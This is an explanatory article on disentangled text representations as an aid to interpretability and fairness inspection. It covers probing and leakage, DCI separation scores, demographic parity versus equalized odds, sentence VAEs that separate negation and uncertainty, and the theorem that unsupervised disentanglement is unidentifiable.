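# Disentangled text representations for interpretable language models and fairness inspection

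## What it means to disentangle a text representation, and why it should help inspection

A text representation is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a neural network produces from a piece of text before it predicts anything. The part of the network that produces it is called the encoder. Language models work on these vectors rather than on words, and so do the classifiers that companies build on top of them to flag abusive posts or rank job applications. A single vector carries many properties of a text, such as its topic, tone, tense and dialect, and often clues to the writer's gender, age or race. A property that differs from text to text is called a factor of variation.

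An ordinary text representation mixes its factors, so nobody can identify a number in it that stands for dialect. Researchers try to build disentangled representations, which encode different factors in different components of the vector. Most early work dealt with images, whose factors (size, position, orientation) have a physical meaning. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) point out in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* that text is harder because it is less clear which of its properties should be separated.

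Much of the interest in disentangling text representations comes from fairness. Decisions about credit, insurance or jobs should not depend on protected attributes such as race or gender, but a person's writing can reveal these even if the person never states them. If a known part of the vector encoded such an attribute, an inspector could examine that part.

### From a sentence to a vector

Suppose a mechanic writes in a job application, "I been fixing engines since I was twelve, and my wife says I'd sleep in the garage." An encoder splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. Each layer then recomputes every token's vector from the tokens around it, so "been" gets a different vector after "I" than after "have". Finally, the encoder combines the sentence into one vector, for instance by averaging the token vectors or by using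 the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. In the base version of BERT, a widely used encoder from 2018, that vector has 768 numbers. A hiring classifier might simply multiply each number by a weight, add the products and recommend an interview if the sum passes a threshold.

The employer has a good reason to care about the years spent on engines. But the sentence also has a joking tone and a dialect that drops "have", and it mentions a wife, so most readers would guess that the writer is a man. All of this is encoded in the same 768 numbers. The classifier puts weights on these numbers rather than on the properties themselves, and ordinary training doesn't tie each number to one property. Training rewards good predictions, and a network can predict just as well with dialect spread over three hundred coordinates as with dialect in a single one.

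Sentences from a single collection can seem to justify a confident label for one number in a representation, even when other collections suggest different labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave a chosen number its highest values. For number 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date, and the top sentences from a collection of novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

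Coordinate 221 was not unusual. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten lists for single coordinates, compared with 14 percent of random lists, but they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four collections. Random directions in the 768-dimensional space looked just as meaningful as single coordinates. The patterns vary between collections partly because each collection occupies its own region of the space and so has different sentences at the far end of any direction. For an inspector, this means that a label that fits a component on one body of text may not fit it on another.

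### Two senses of "disentangled"

In its more ambitious sense, "disentangled" means that each factor has its own component. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) give the example of pictures of faces, with separate dimensions for face size, hairstyle, eye colour and expression. In the mechanic's sentence, changing "my wife" to "my husband" would shift the component for gender and leave those for dialect and tone unchanged. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that finding such components without labels is impossible unless one builds in assumptions about the model and the data.

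"Disentangled" also has a narrower meaning that concerns one attribute chosen in advance. In *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2023) call a representation disentangled with respect to gender if it is statistically independent of gender, so that nobody could guess the writer's gender from the vector better than chance. They regard this as a first step towards full separation.

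A vector can meet either standard without meeting the other. If every factor has its own component, including gender, the writer's gender is easy to read from the vector. Training that removes gender may leave topic, tone and dialect as tangled as before, and an inspector then has no gender component to examine. The two senses are connected because deleting the gender component from a vector with one component per factor should leave a remainder that carries no information about gender.

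In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) built an encoder that lets sensitive attributes be edited separately. It reserves one component of the vector for each sensitive attribute and uses the rest for everything else. Training pushes each reserved component to predict its own attribute and to share no information with the other reserved components or the rest of the vector. Properties in the rest can stay mixed together because nobody plans to edit them. This partial separation is about as much as the fairness application needs.

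### The argument for inspection

The case for disentangling as an aid to inspection runs roughly as follows.

1. Different factors sit in different, known components of the representation.
2. An inspector can therefore see which factors a prediction uses, by seeing which components it uses.
3. The inspector can also read the component that holds a protected attribute, drop it, or vary it and watch the decision.
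4. So the inspector can find out whether decisions rest on the attribute, and can put a stop to it if they do.

Zhang and colleagues use hate speech detection to argue for the second step. Classifiers trained on tweets rated for toxicity tend to flag tweets by Black writers too often, because African American English is correlated with the label "toxic" in the training data. This correlation is spurious, meaning that it holds in the data but isn't a valid reason to flag a tweet. A weight on a jumbled vector hides the correlation, but if dialect had its own component, a large weight on that component would expose it.

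Creager and colleagues intended the components tied to sensitive attributes to be dropped, either alone or in combination. For example, removing the components for gender, race and age together is meant to guard against a classifier that treats women fairly but not Black women over sixty. The encoder needs people's attributes during training but not afterwards, which helps because the law often restricts collecting them. Their experiments used images and a table of crime statistics, so they leave open whether text can be disentangled as cleanly.

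Varying an attribute can also show how much a model relies on its proxies. A hiring model that never receives the applicant's gender can still respond to the word "wife". *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) re-encodes each record as a pair, the attribute and a remainder that is independent of it. The auditor changes the attribute, uses a decoder to rebuild the full record from the pair, and feeds the result to the model under audit. Because the remainder contains no information about the attribute, every proxy has to change when the attribute does, so any change in the output measures the attribute's total influence, both direct and through proxies.

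The researchers tested the disentangled audit on a toy model that adds two numbers, x and y, and ignores the other columns of its data, including 2x and x². A standard audit assigns those extra columns no influence. The disentangled audit assigns 2x and x² the same influence as x, which is right because x can be worked out from either. It worked with a representation that the researchers had built by hand to be perfect. Errors in how a representation separates features carry over into the audit, so with a learned representation the estimates were less consistent, and on some records a column of pure noise appeared to affect the sum.

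So the argument depends on three assumptions. First, the component must contain all the information about the attribute, because deleting it achieves little if a copy remains elsewhere in the vector. Second, it must be possible to trace how the model uses the component, not just detect its presence. Third, removing the attribute must make the decisions fair, which depends on the definition of fairness.

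### Probes and leakage

The usual way to check where an attribute is encoded is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the vectors a frozen encoder produces for labelled texts. If the probe does better than chance on texts it has not seen, the vectors contain information about the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, say that such an attribute has "leaked", and call an attribute "guarded" if no such classifier can predict it. Leakage is how well a probe recovers an attribute from a component that is supposed to lack it. With two equally common groups, 50 percent accuracy means no detectable leakage.

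Correlations in the test data can make a probe's score misleading. If men wrote 80 percent of the cheerful tweets in a dataset and women wrote 80 percent of the gloomy ones, a probe could score 80 percent on gender from sentiment alone. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their probes on balanced data, where sentiment does not predict gender. A low score can also mislead, because the probe may be too weak and a larger one might find what it missed.

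Checking that a component holds all of an attribute requires probing both inside and outside it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, call a probe's accuracy inside the component retention and its accuracy outside leakage. They located gender in BERT vectors of short biographies using both an ordinary linear classifier, whose weights give the directions that best separate men from women, and LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept. Each method found a small set of directions from which a probe could predict gender as well as from the whole vector. A probe found almost no information about gender outside the LEACE directions, but it still found a good deal outside the classifier's directions.

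BERT stores gender redundantly, and at least two different sets of directions could be mistaken for the only gender component. An inspector who probed only within the classifier's directions could not detect this redundancy, and would delete those directions believing that this removed all the gender information.

Even a perfect probing result does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this by training encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. The encoders were then probed for tense on ordinary sentences. Probing accuracy was 82.8 percent for one of these encoders and 82.9 percent for a matching encoder trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Guessing would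 give 50 percent. Results were similar when probing for whether the subject was singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on another task. When encoders trained on the full data started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to around 60 percent, which is still above chance. In another experiment, on artificial data, encoders picked up a property that the researchers had added to the text as random noise.

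Finding information in a representation doesn't show that the model uses it. A hiring model's vectors may encode gender in a way any probe can detect, even if gender has no effect on the hiring decision. Probing alone can't distinguish that model from one that rejects women because of their gender. To establish use, one has to change the component that encodes gender and see whether the decision changes. The argument for disentanglement therefore depends more on being able to vary a component than on being able to read it.

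### Scoring the separation

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores for how close a representation comes to having one component per factor, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) restated them in *DCI-ES* in the form given here. All three require data with known true factors. To compute them, researchers train a probe to predict each factor from the whole vector and record how much each component contributes to the prediction. For a linear probe on standardised inputs, this contribution is the size of the component's weight. The results form a table with a row for each component and a column for each factor, scaled so that each column sums to 1.

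Disentanglement measures whether a component serves one factor or several. Dividing the entries of the component's row by their total gives shares p, and the component's score is 1 + Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the factors and the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. The score is 1 when the component matters for a single factor and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. The score of the whole representation is the average of the component scores weighted by importance, so dead components do not count.

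A feature here is a single unit or direction that someone reads as standing for one property. If gender and tone are the only two concepts, a feature with importance 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for tone has a disentanglement of 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, which is about 0.53. The logarithm makes small impurities lower the score sharply, so even a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores only 0.92. A score of 0.53 therefore doesn't mean that the feature is half about gender, since gender accounts for nine-tenths of its importance.

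Completeness applies the same formula down a column, with the number of components as the base of the logarithm, and measures how concentrated a factor is in one component. Suppose a vector has five features. Four share gender equally and respond to nothing else, and the fifth holds tone. Every feature has a perfect disentanglement of 1, but the completeness of gender is 1 − log₅ 4, about 0.14. An inspector who finds one clean gender feature and deletes it leaves three others in place. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found high disentanglement but low completeness in features extracted from two language models. A probe generally needed about ten features per concept before its accuracy levelled off.

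Informativeness is how well the probe predicts a factor from the whole vector, expressed as 1 minus the error. (The 2018 version uses the error itself, so lower is better.) It can be perfect while the other two scores are zero. Suppose a vector has two numbers, gender plus tone and gender minus tone, with the two factors independent and on the same scale. A linear probe can recover gender exactly by adding the numbers and halving the result. But both numbers matter equally for both factors, so an inspector can't remove gender and keep tone by deleting numbers. Eastwood and colleagues use a linear mixture like this to show why probing accuracy alone cannot measure separation.

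The scores also depend on the kind of probe. Eastwood and Williams tested several encoders on computer-drawn teapots that varied in viewing angle and colour. Principal component analysis, a classical way of compressing data, had a disentanglement of 0.29 with a linear probe and 0.50 with a random forest, which can pick up nonlinear relationships. Comparisons between papers therefore mean little unless the probes match. Naowarat and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for language. The scores require a known list of true factors, ideally with one dimension each, and natural text has no such list.

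### Two standards for a fair decision

If the separation succeeds, the vector that reaches the classifier contains nothing about group membership. Whether the decisions are then fair depends on the standard. Demographic parity requires the rate of positive decisions to be the same for every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds as an alternative. It requires every group to have the same true positive rate, here the share of qualified applicants whom the employer invites, and the same false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom it invites. In the following invented example, each group has a hundred applicants.

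| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Invitations to qualified applicants | 45 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Invitations to unqualified applicants | 5 | 20 |
| Share of all applicants with an invitation | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Demographic parity holds exactly, but equalized odds fails badly because a qualified applicant from group B has a much lower chance of acceptance than an equally qualified one from group A. Accepting unqualified applicants from group B brings the group's overall acceptance rate up to group A's. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which one group gets proper decisions, the other gets random ones, and parity still holds.

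An employer can also satisfy equalized odds while inviting the two groups at different rates. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are qualified, and the employer invites exactly those applicants. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero, but their invitation rates are 60 and 30 percent. Hardt, Price and Srebro consider it an advantage of equalized odds that a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies it.

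Under parity, the employer invites the same number r from each group, so it makes at least |60 − r| mistakes in group A and |r − 30| in group B, for a total of at least 30. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind for representations that hide group membership, and shows that the minimum error grows as they hide it better.

Removing the attribute from the vector guarantees demographic parity but not equalized odds. If the vector is independent of gender, so is anything computed from it, and Colombo and colleagues accordingly call such decisions "fair in some sense". Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that on balanced data a guarded representation guarantees both criteria. Their proof for demographic parity is sound, but the table above, where groups and qualifications are balanced, is a counterexample for equalized odds. If the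 representation is a single number, 1 for an invitation and 0 for none, each group has half of the ones and half of the zeros. No probe could then recover the group, yet the true positive rates are still 90 and 60 percent.

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no fixed representation can guarantee parity for every classifier and every population. A university that certifies an encoder on last year's applicants has no assurance about this year's if the mix of people within each group has changed. For text, Shen, Han and colleagues compared a range of methods for removing bias in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022) and found that hiding the attribute in the vectors did not ensure fair decisions.

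## Sentence autoencoders that separate negation, uncertainty and content

A sentence autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the sentence from its vector. Researchers call the vector latent because the data contain only the sentences, and they call the space of possible vectors the latent space. The decoder makes these models attractive for inspection because an inspector can change one number in the vector, decode the result and read it. Making the same change to a BERT vector gives the inspector only 768 numbers and no text.

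### The variational autoencoder

Most work on separating factors of text uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) adapted to sentences. The VAE processes each training sentence x as follows.

1. The encoder reads x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension, so it places the sentence in a region rather than at a point.
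2. The model draws a vector z from that region by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
3. The decoder assigns a probability to each word of x in turn, given z and the words before it.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss.

Loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction loss, −E[log p(x|z)], is small when the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the encoder's distribution for this sentence, q(z|x), lies from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal. For one dimension it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but z is then noise that holds no information about the sentence. Encoding the sentence more precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, raises the term to about 2.3. The weight β sets how strongly the loss penalizes this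 information, and a plain VAE has β = 1.

Without the KL term, an encoder could place sentences at distant points, and the decoder would not be trained on the gaps between them. The KL term pulls sentences into a shared region, so the decoder has to produce plausible sentences from any reasonably probable point. This matters when an inspector changes one number in a sentence's vector, because the altered vector usually doesn't correspond to any sentence in the training data.

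The KL term also causes trouble with text. A decoder that sees the preceding words can often guess the next one without z. For example, after "easy to", a product review is likely to continue with "use" or "clean". Since any information in z adds to the loss, training can settle on μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every sentence, with a decoder that ignores z and works as an ordinary language model. This is called posterior collapse. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, observed it in small VAEs trained on artificial sentences that gave a person's name, occupation, city and year. With β = 1, the average KL term was 0.02, so the vectors held almost no information. Lowering β to 0.2 raised the KL term to 4.25 and cut the reconstruction loss from 13.48 to 9.72.

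### One number for negation, one for uncertainty

The sentence "Trees might not have leaves" adds negation and uncertainty to the content "trees have leaves". Formal semantics treats the three as independent, since a speaker can add or drop either operator without changing the rest. Vasilakes, Zerva and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Representations of Negation and Uncertainty*, tested whether a VAE can learn to represent them independently. Their latent vector has 64 numbers, with one for negation, one for uncertainty and 62 for content. The encoder and decoder are LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word. The researchers kept the KL weights very low, at 0.005 for negation and uncertainty and 0.01 for content, because higher weights tended to make the reconstructions worse.

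The labels came from a corpus of product reviews annotated for negation and uncertainty, which yielded 14,000 short sentences. These were too few to train a fluent decoder, so the researchers added 100,000 sentences from Amazon reviews and labelled them automatically with two simple classifiers. Each classifier looks only at twenty words, among them "not", "never" and "without" for negation and "might", "maybe" and "seems" for uncertainty. On test sentences from the annotated corpus, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.95. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and 1 is perfect.)

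Vasilakes and colleagues compared several training objectives, starting with the VAE loss alone. The informativeness objective adds a linear classifier on the negation number and another on the uncertainty number, and trains the encoder to make both accurate. The content numbers have no labels. Two more objectives are meant to keep each factor out of the wrong components. One trains the encoder against classifiers that predict a factor from a component that should not contain it, and the other penalises mutual information, the amount that one component reveals about another.

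After training, the researchers fitted probes to each component. Scores a little above 0.5 are close to guessing.

| Probe (F1 score) | VAE loss alone | With informativeness | With all objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation from the negation number | 0.530 | 0.961 | 0.967 |
| Uncertainty from the uncertainty number | 0.562 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Uncertainty from the negation number | 0.533 | 0.544 | 0.537 |
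| Negation from the uncertainty number | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.548 |
| Negation from the content numbers | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.557 |
| Uncertainty from the content numbers | 0.665 | 0.649 | 0.551 |

Most of the separation came from the labels. With the VAE loss alone, the single numbers meant to represent negation and uncertainty were nearly useless, because nothing tied them to those properties. The extra objectives mainly reduced leakage from the content numbers. The test set also includes automatically labelled Amazon sentences, so the near-perfect scores partly measure agreement with the two twenty-word lists used to label them.

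The low leakage scores also call for some caution. The researchers estimate that the full model's negation number shares 0.444 units of mutual information with negation, and that the content numbers share 0.147, a third as much. A linear probe recovers almost none of the negation information in the content numbers, so either the estimate is too high or a stronger probe would recover more than the table suggests.

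The same estimates are used to compute the mutual information gap, a common score for separation. This is the best component's information about a factor minus the second-best component's, divided by the factor's entropy (the total uncertainty about it). About a fifth of the test sentences contain a negation, which gives an entropy of 0.51, so the gap for negation is (0.444 − 0.147) / 0.51, or about 0.58. With the informativeness objective alone, the median gap was about 0.4. On a second dataset, built with Yelp reviews, the gap was about 0.4 and the extra objectives made little difference.

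### Changing the negation number alone

Vasilakes and colleagues encoded a test sentence from a phone accessory review, "but it does not fit the tmo galaxy s," as 64 numbers. They replaced the number representing negation with a value for non-negated sentences, left the other 63 unchanged and ran the decoder, which produced "but it does fit fit the net galaxy s." The new sentence is no longer negated and is still about whether something fits a phone, but the decoder also repeated "fit" and changed "tmo" to "net".

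The repeated word keeps the sentence at its original length. A linear regression on the content numbers explained 90 percent of the variation in sentence length, so the decoder tends to produce a sentence of the same length whatever the negation number is. This makes a negation easier to remove than to add, because another word can replace "not", but a new negation has to replace a word already in the sentence. With all objectives, 87 percent of changes from negated to affirmative succeeded, but only 38 percent of changes in the other direction did. For uncertainty, 86 percent of removals and 36 percent of additions succeeded. When the researchers tried to negate "used for months and it is still going strong", the decoder changed "months" to "now" and added no negation.

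Even successful edits can change the content. A review of a grill griddle that "is extremely well made" became a review of a corkscrew that "is not well made". The decoder also changes content when nothing is edited, and in one case it reconstructed "going home early" as "going home movies". BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.52 between input and reconstruction on the training sentences but 0.14 on the test sentences. If a model that rates products gave the two versions of the griddle review different ratings, an inspector could not tell whether the negation or the change of product was the cause.

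Such edits have two more limits. Their success rates depend on the model's own encoder, which rereads the decoded sentence to determine whether its status has changed. Also, because the model has only one negation number per sentence, it cannot represent which clause a "not" applies to. Vasilakes and colleagues assumed that it applies to the whole statement, and trained on short, single-statement sentences to make this roughly true.

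### Separation with fewer labels

Negation is unusually easy to label because a short list of words identifies it well, but most other factors are harder to label. In *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, Felhi (2023) separated factors without labels by using the architecture of the network, the Transformer. BERT and current language models also use this architecture, whose main mechanism is attention. The network compares the query at each position in the text with the keys of other positions, then gives that position a mixture of their values, weighted by how well the keys match the query.

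Attention can also turn a sentence of any length into a fixed number of latent variables. In *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice* (2020), the network has one learned vector for each latent variable, and each vector collects information from the sentence. Felhi's first model, ADVAE, uses attention both to encode and decode its latent vectors. It learned to represent the main syntactic roles, such as the subject, in separate variables.

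Felhi's second model, QKVAE, uses one group of latent variables to form the decoder's keys and another to form its values. The values come to encode units of meaning and the keys their arrangement, so changing only the keys can turn an active sentence into a passive one. In tests that moved syntax or meaning from one sentence to another, QKVAE performed as well as an earlier model trained on 50,000 annotated examples. However, the method relies on the architecture having a part suited to each factor. Keys suit arrangement and values suit meaning, but no part of attention would naturally encode a writer's dialect or gender.

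Mercatali and Freitas (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, gave each factor of text a discrete variable with the right number of values, two for gender and three for tense. A normal distribution suits factors that vary smoothly, like size in a picture, but most factors of text are discrete. A verb, for example, is in the past, present or future tense. Gradient-based training cannot handle a sudden jump from one value to another, so the model uses an approximation called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise to the log probability of each value, divides by a temperature τ, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. As τ approaches 0, almost all the weight falls on a single value.

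In image models, a β above 1 encourages separation but worsens reconstruction. Mercatali and Freitas instead split the KL term into three parts and changed only the total correlation (TC), which measures how much the latent variables depend on each other. They replaced it with γ|TC − C|, where γ is fixed at 50 and the target C rises from 0 to 30 during training. They raise the target to counter posterior collapse. As written, however, the term encourages more dependence as C rises, because independent variables have a total correlation of zero. It is therefore hard to say how much this term contributed to the results.

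On dSentences, a set of 37,000 sentences annotated for nine factors, the model separated every factor except verb style (gerund or infinitive). The best continuous model separated seven, and two earlier models designed for text separated three each. Changing the tense variable turned "you will not attend the party" into "you did not attend the party" and "you do not attend the party". A competing model produced "you did not join the wedding".

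The loss uses no labels for individual sentences, but the researchers had to specify the number of factors and the number of values for each. They took these numbers from the dataset's description, but a set of job applications has no such description. Six of the nine factors have two values, so someone still has to decode examples to find out which variable encodes gender and which encodes negation.

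Separation was unreliable with less guidance. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi generated 720,000 artificial sentences with exactly known factors by combining 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities in three sentence patterns. They gave each model four latent numbers for the four factors but no labels. With β = 0.2, the model used only one of the four numbers in every run. Scores for the same method varied so much between random starts that no method clearly won. The method that appeared most often among the top scores on these sentences did poorly on a second set with more varied grammar.

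The metrics were also inconsistent with one another. The researchers built a perfectly separated representation by hand, and it scored 100 percent on three of six metrics but less than 5 percent on another. When they spread each factor over two dimensions, the mutual information gap dropped from 81 to 6 percent, although the factors were still perfectly separate.

In another test, the researchers trained models on strings of four symbols and changed one latent number at a time. With an ideal representation, each number controlled its own symbol. In the model that scored highest on one separation metric, the first number changed only the first symbol, and the other three numbers had no effect. An inspector who trusted the score would have expected the numbers to control all four symbols.

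### Latent spaces on large language models

The models above learned to generate text from small sentence datasets, which is one reason they could replace "griddle" with "corkscrew". Later work uses the decoder of a pretrained language model. *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into Variational Autoencoders* (2021) showed that fine-tuning alone can turn such a model into a VAE. *LlaMaVAE* (2023) connected a 768-dimensional latent vector to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA decoder and kept most of the decoder's parameters fixed during training.

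Zhang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, applied the approach to short scientific explanations such as "animals require oxygen for survival". The main model, Optimus, combines a BERT encoder with a decoder based on GPT-2. Every layer of the decoder can attend to the latent vector as if it were an extra word. Each factor is a word in a particular role, such as "animal" as the subject, and corresponds to a region of the latent space, so it doesn't need its own dimension. A sentence lies where the regions for its words and roles overlap.

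Zhang moved sentences between regions using a decision tree trained to distinguish sentences with the verb "causes" from those with "means". The tree tests one latent dimension after another, so a path through it shows which dimensions to change and in which direction. Of 100 sentences with "cause", 71 ended up with "mean". "Fire causes chemical change" became "fire means chemical change", but only after intermediate sentences such as "smoke can cause harm to organisms". Because the regions overlap considerably, a step meant to change the verb can also change the subject.

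The thesis also puts rules of inference into a latent space, using the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B as the decoder. In the best set-up, accuracy on mathematical derivations rose from 38 to 66 percent. The latent space did not help when expressions differed from those in training only in their variables, and accuracy was 1.9 percent with or without it.

Pretrained decoders make posterior collapse more likely. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) explain in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* that a pretrained model already predicts its own answers as well as possible without a latent variable z, so a model that ignores z has the lowest possible loss from the start. They wanted z to hold the strategy behind an answer, such as the choice of sorting algorithm. Their loss gives extra weight to words that were hard for the original model to predict, because strategies often diverge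 there. It also measures reconstruction as a fraction of the original model's loss, so that the KL term doesn't overwhelm a reconstruction loss that is already small.

They tested the method with Qwen2.5 models on six kinds of artificial problem, including sorting, addition and finding a path through a grid. The standard loss preserved the quality of the answers but left z unused or unrelated to strategy. With the new loss, the same z tended to produce the same strategy on different problems of one kind. But the same region of latent space could stand for different strategies in different kinds of problem. An inspector would therefore need to know the task before labelling a region, just as the labels for BERT's coordinates depended on the collection of text.

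*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) replaces the feed-forward part of a Transformer block, which processes each position separately, with a unit that samples a small latent state. An inspector can then examine many local states rather than one vector for a whole sentence.

### What an inspector can read

The model of Vasilakes and colleagues represents a sentence as a vector in which one number encodes whether the sentence contains a negation and another whether it expresses uncertainty. If a hiring classifier used these vectors, its weights on the two numbers would give some indication of whether it penalises applicants who write "I might" or "perhaps". In a mechanic's application, dialect and the mention of a wife would still be mixed with information about engines in the 62 numbers that encode content.

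Mercatali and Freitas include a variable for gender, which they could switch with 90 percent accuracy on dSentences and 89 percent on Yelp reviews. In the Yelp data, however, they determined gender from the pronouns in each sentence. A reviewer who writes "he told me he could exchange them" may well be a woman. An audit for discrimination against applicants needs the writer's gender, but this variable holds the gender of the people mentioned.

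Fairness tests are rare in this line of work. Vasilakes and colleagues note that others might use representation learning to discriminate, but neither they nor Mercatali and Freitas compared a classifier's decisions across groups of people. Both teams tested only the vectors and the decoded sentences.

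## Why separation needs labels or assumptions, and a fairness test on 12,600 image models

The sentence autoencoders that separated factors well all had labels or other guidance, and with less guidance the results depended on the random initialization. A theorem by Locatello and colleagues explains why better training alone cannot fix this. If independent factors produced a dataset, a thorough mixture of those factors could have produced exactly the same data, so no method can identify the original factors from the data alone.

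### Two pairs of factors that no data can tell apart

Suppose that two numbers lie behind every text in a collection. One, z₁, measures the strength of the dialect, and the other, z₂, measures how joking the tone is. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and v = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

The variables u and v each have a variance of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v, like z₁ and z₂, are independent standard normals. On a plot, the texts form a round cloud that looks the same when rotated.

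Yet u and v each mix dialect and tone. If a writer strengthens the dialect by one unit and keeps the tone, u rises by 0.71 and v falls by 0.71. If one decoder writes texts from z₁ and z₂, a second could take u and v, compute z₁ = (u − v) / √2 and z₂ = (u + v) / √2, and then proceed like the first. Given standard normal noise, both decoders produce any given text with the same probability, so no one can tell from the texts which pair is the true one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even an infinite amount of data would not help.

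The general theorem covers any number d > 1 of independent factors, whose joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each mapping the range of z onto itself, that meet two conditions:

- P(f(z) ≤ c) = P(z ≤ c) for every c, so the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere, so a change in any one old factor changes all the new ones.

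A representation that perfectly separates the old factors is thus completely entangled with respect to the new ones, and the reverse.

The proof reduces every case to the rotation. It uses each factor's cumulative distribution function to convert the factor into a variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, then converts that variable into a standard normal. It rotates the normals with a matrix that has no zero entries and reverses the two conversions. The theorem applies only to independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

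### What can settle the choice

The theorem rules out separation from data alone for arbitrary data, but separation may still be possible with assumptions about how the data arose. For example, if the factors are not normally distributed and the data are a linear mixture of them, independent component analysis can recover them. Two independent numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore not independent, which distinguishes them from the original ones. This guarantee fails for neural networks, because they can bend the diamond back into a square and make the new coordinates independent too.

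Labels are a more direct way to make the choice. In the example, a modest number of texts with known dialect scores would rule out u and v. Weaker information, such as pairs of observations that differ in only a few factors, can also be enough.

Variational autoencoders already contain some assumptions, for instance that the encoder adds noise to each latent dimension independently. To test whether these were enough for separation in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of autoencoder, seven image datasets, six strengths of regularization (the pressure towards separation) and 50 random starts per setting. None of the six methods was consistently best. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in separation scores, method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest was due to the random start.

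The researchers also could not find the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other quantities available during training had no clear relation to separation. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on a different dataset in only 59.3 percent of trials. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusion.

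In the experiments, most of the methods made the dimensions of the noisy sample z more independent, as intended. But downstream classifiers usually take the encoder's mean μ, and the dimensions of μ generally became more dependent on each other as the regularization grew stronger. An inspector who relied on the training objective would overestimate how separate the dimensions of μ are.

### Unfair predictions about unrelated attributes

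Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) used the same 12,600 models in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* to test whether classifiers built on better-separated representations treat groups more equally. In their causal set-up, several independent factors produce an image through an unknown mixing process. One factor is the classifier's target, and another is a sensitive attribute that should not affect the prediction. The encoder learns from unlabelled images, and the classifier learns from the encoder's vectors and the target labels. Nobody records the sensitive attribute until the evaluation, to mimic a company that may not collect it.

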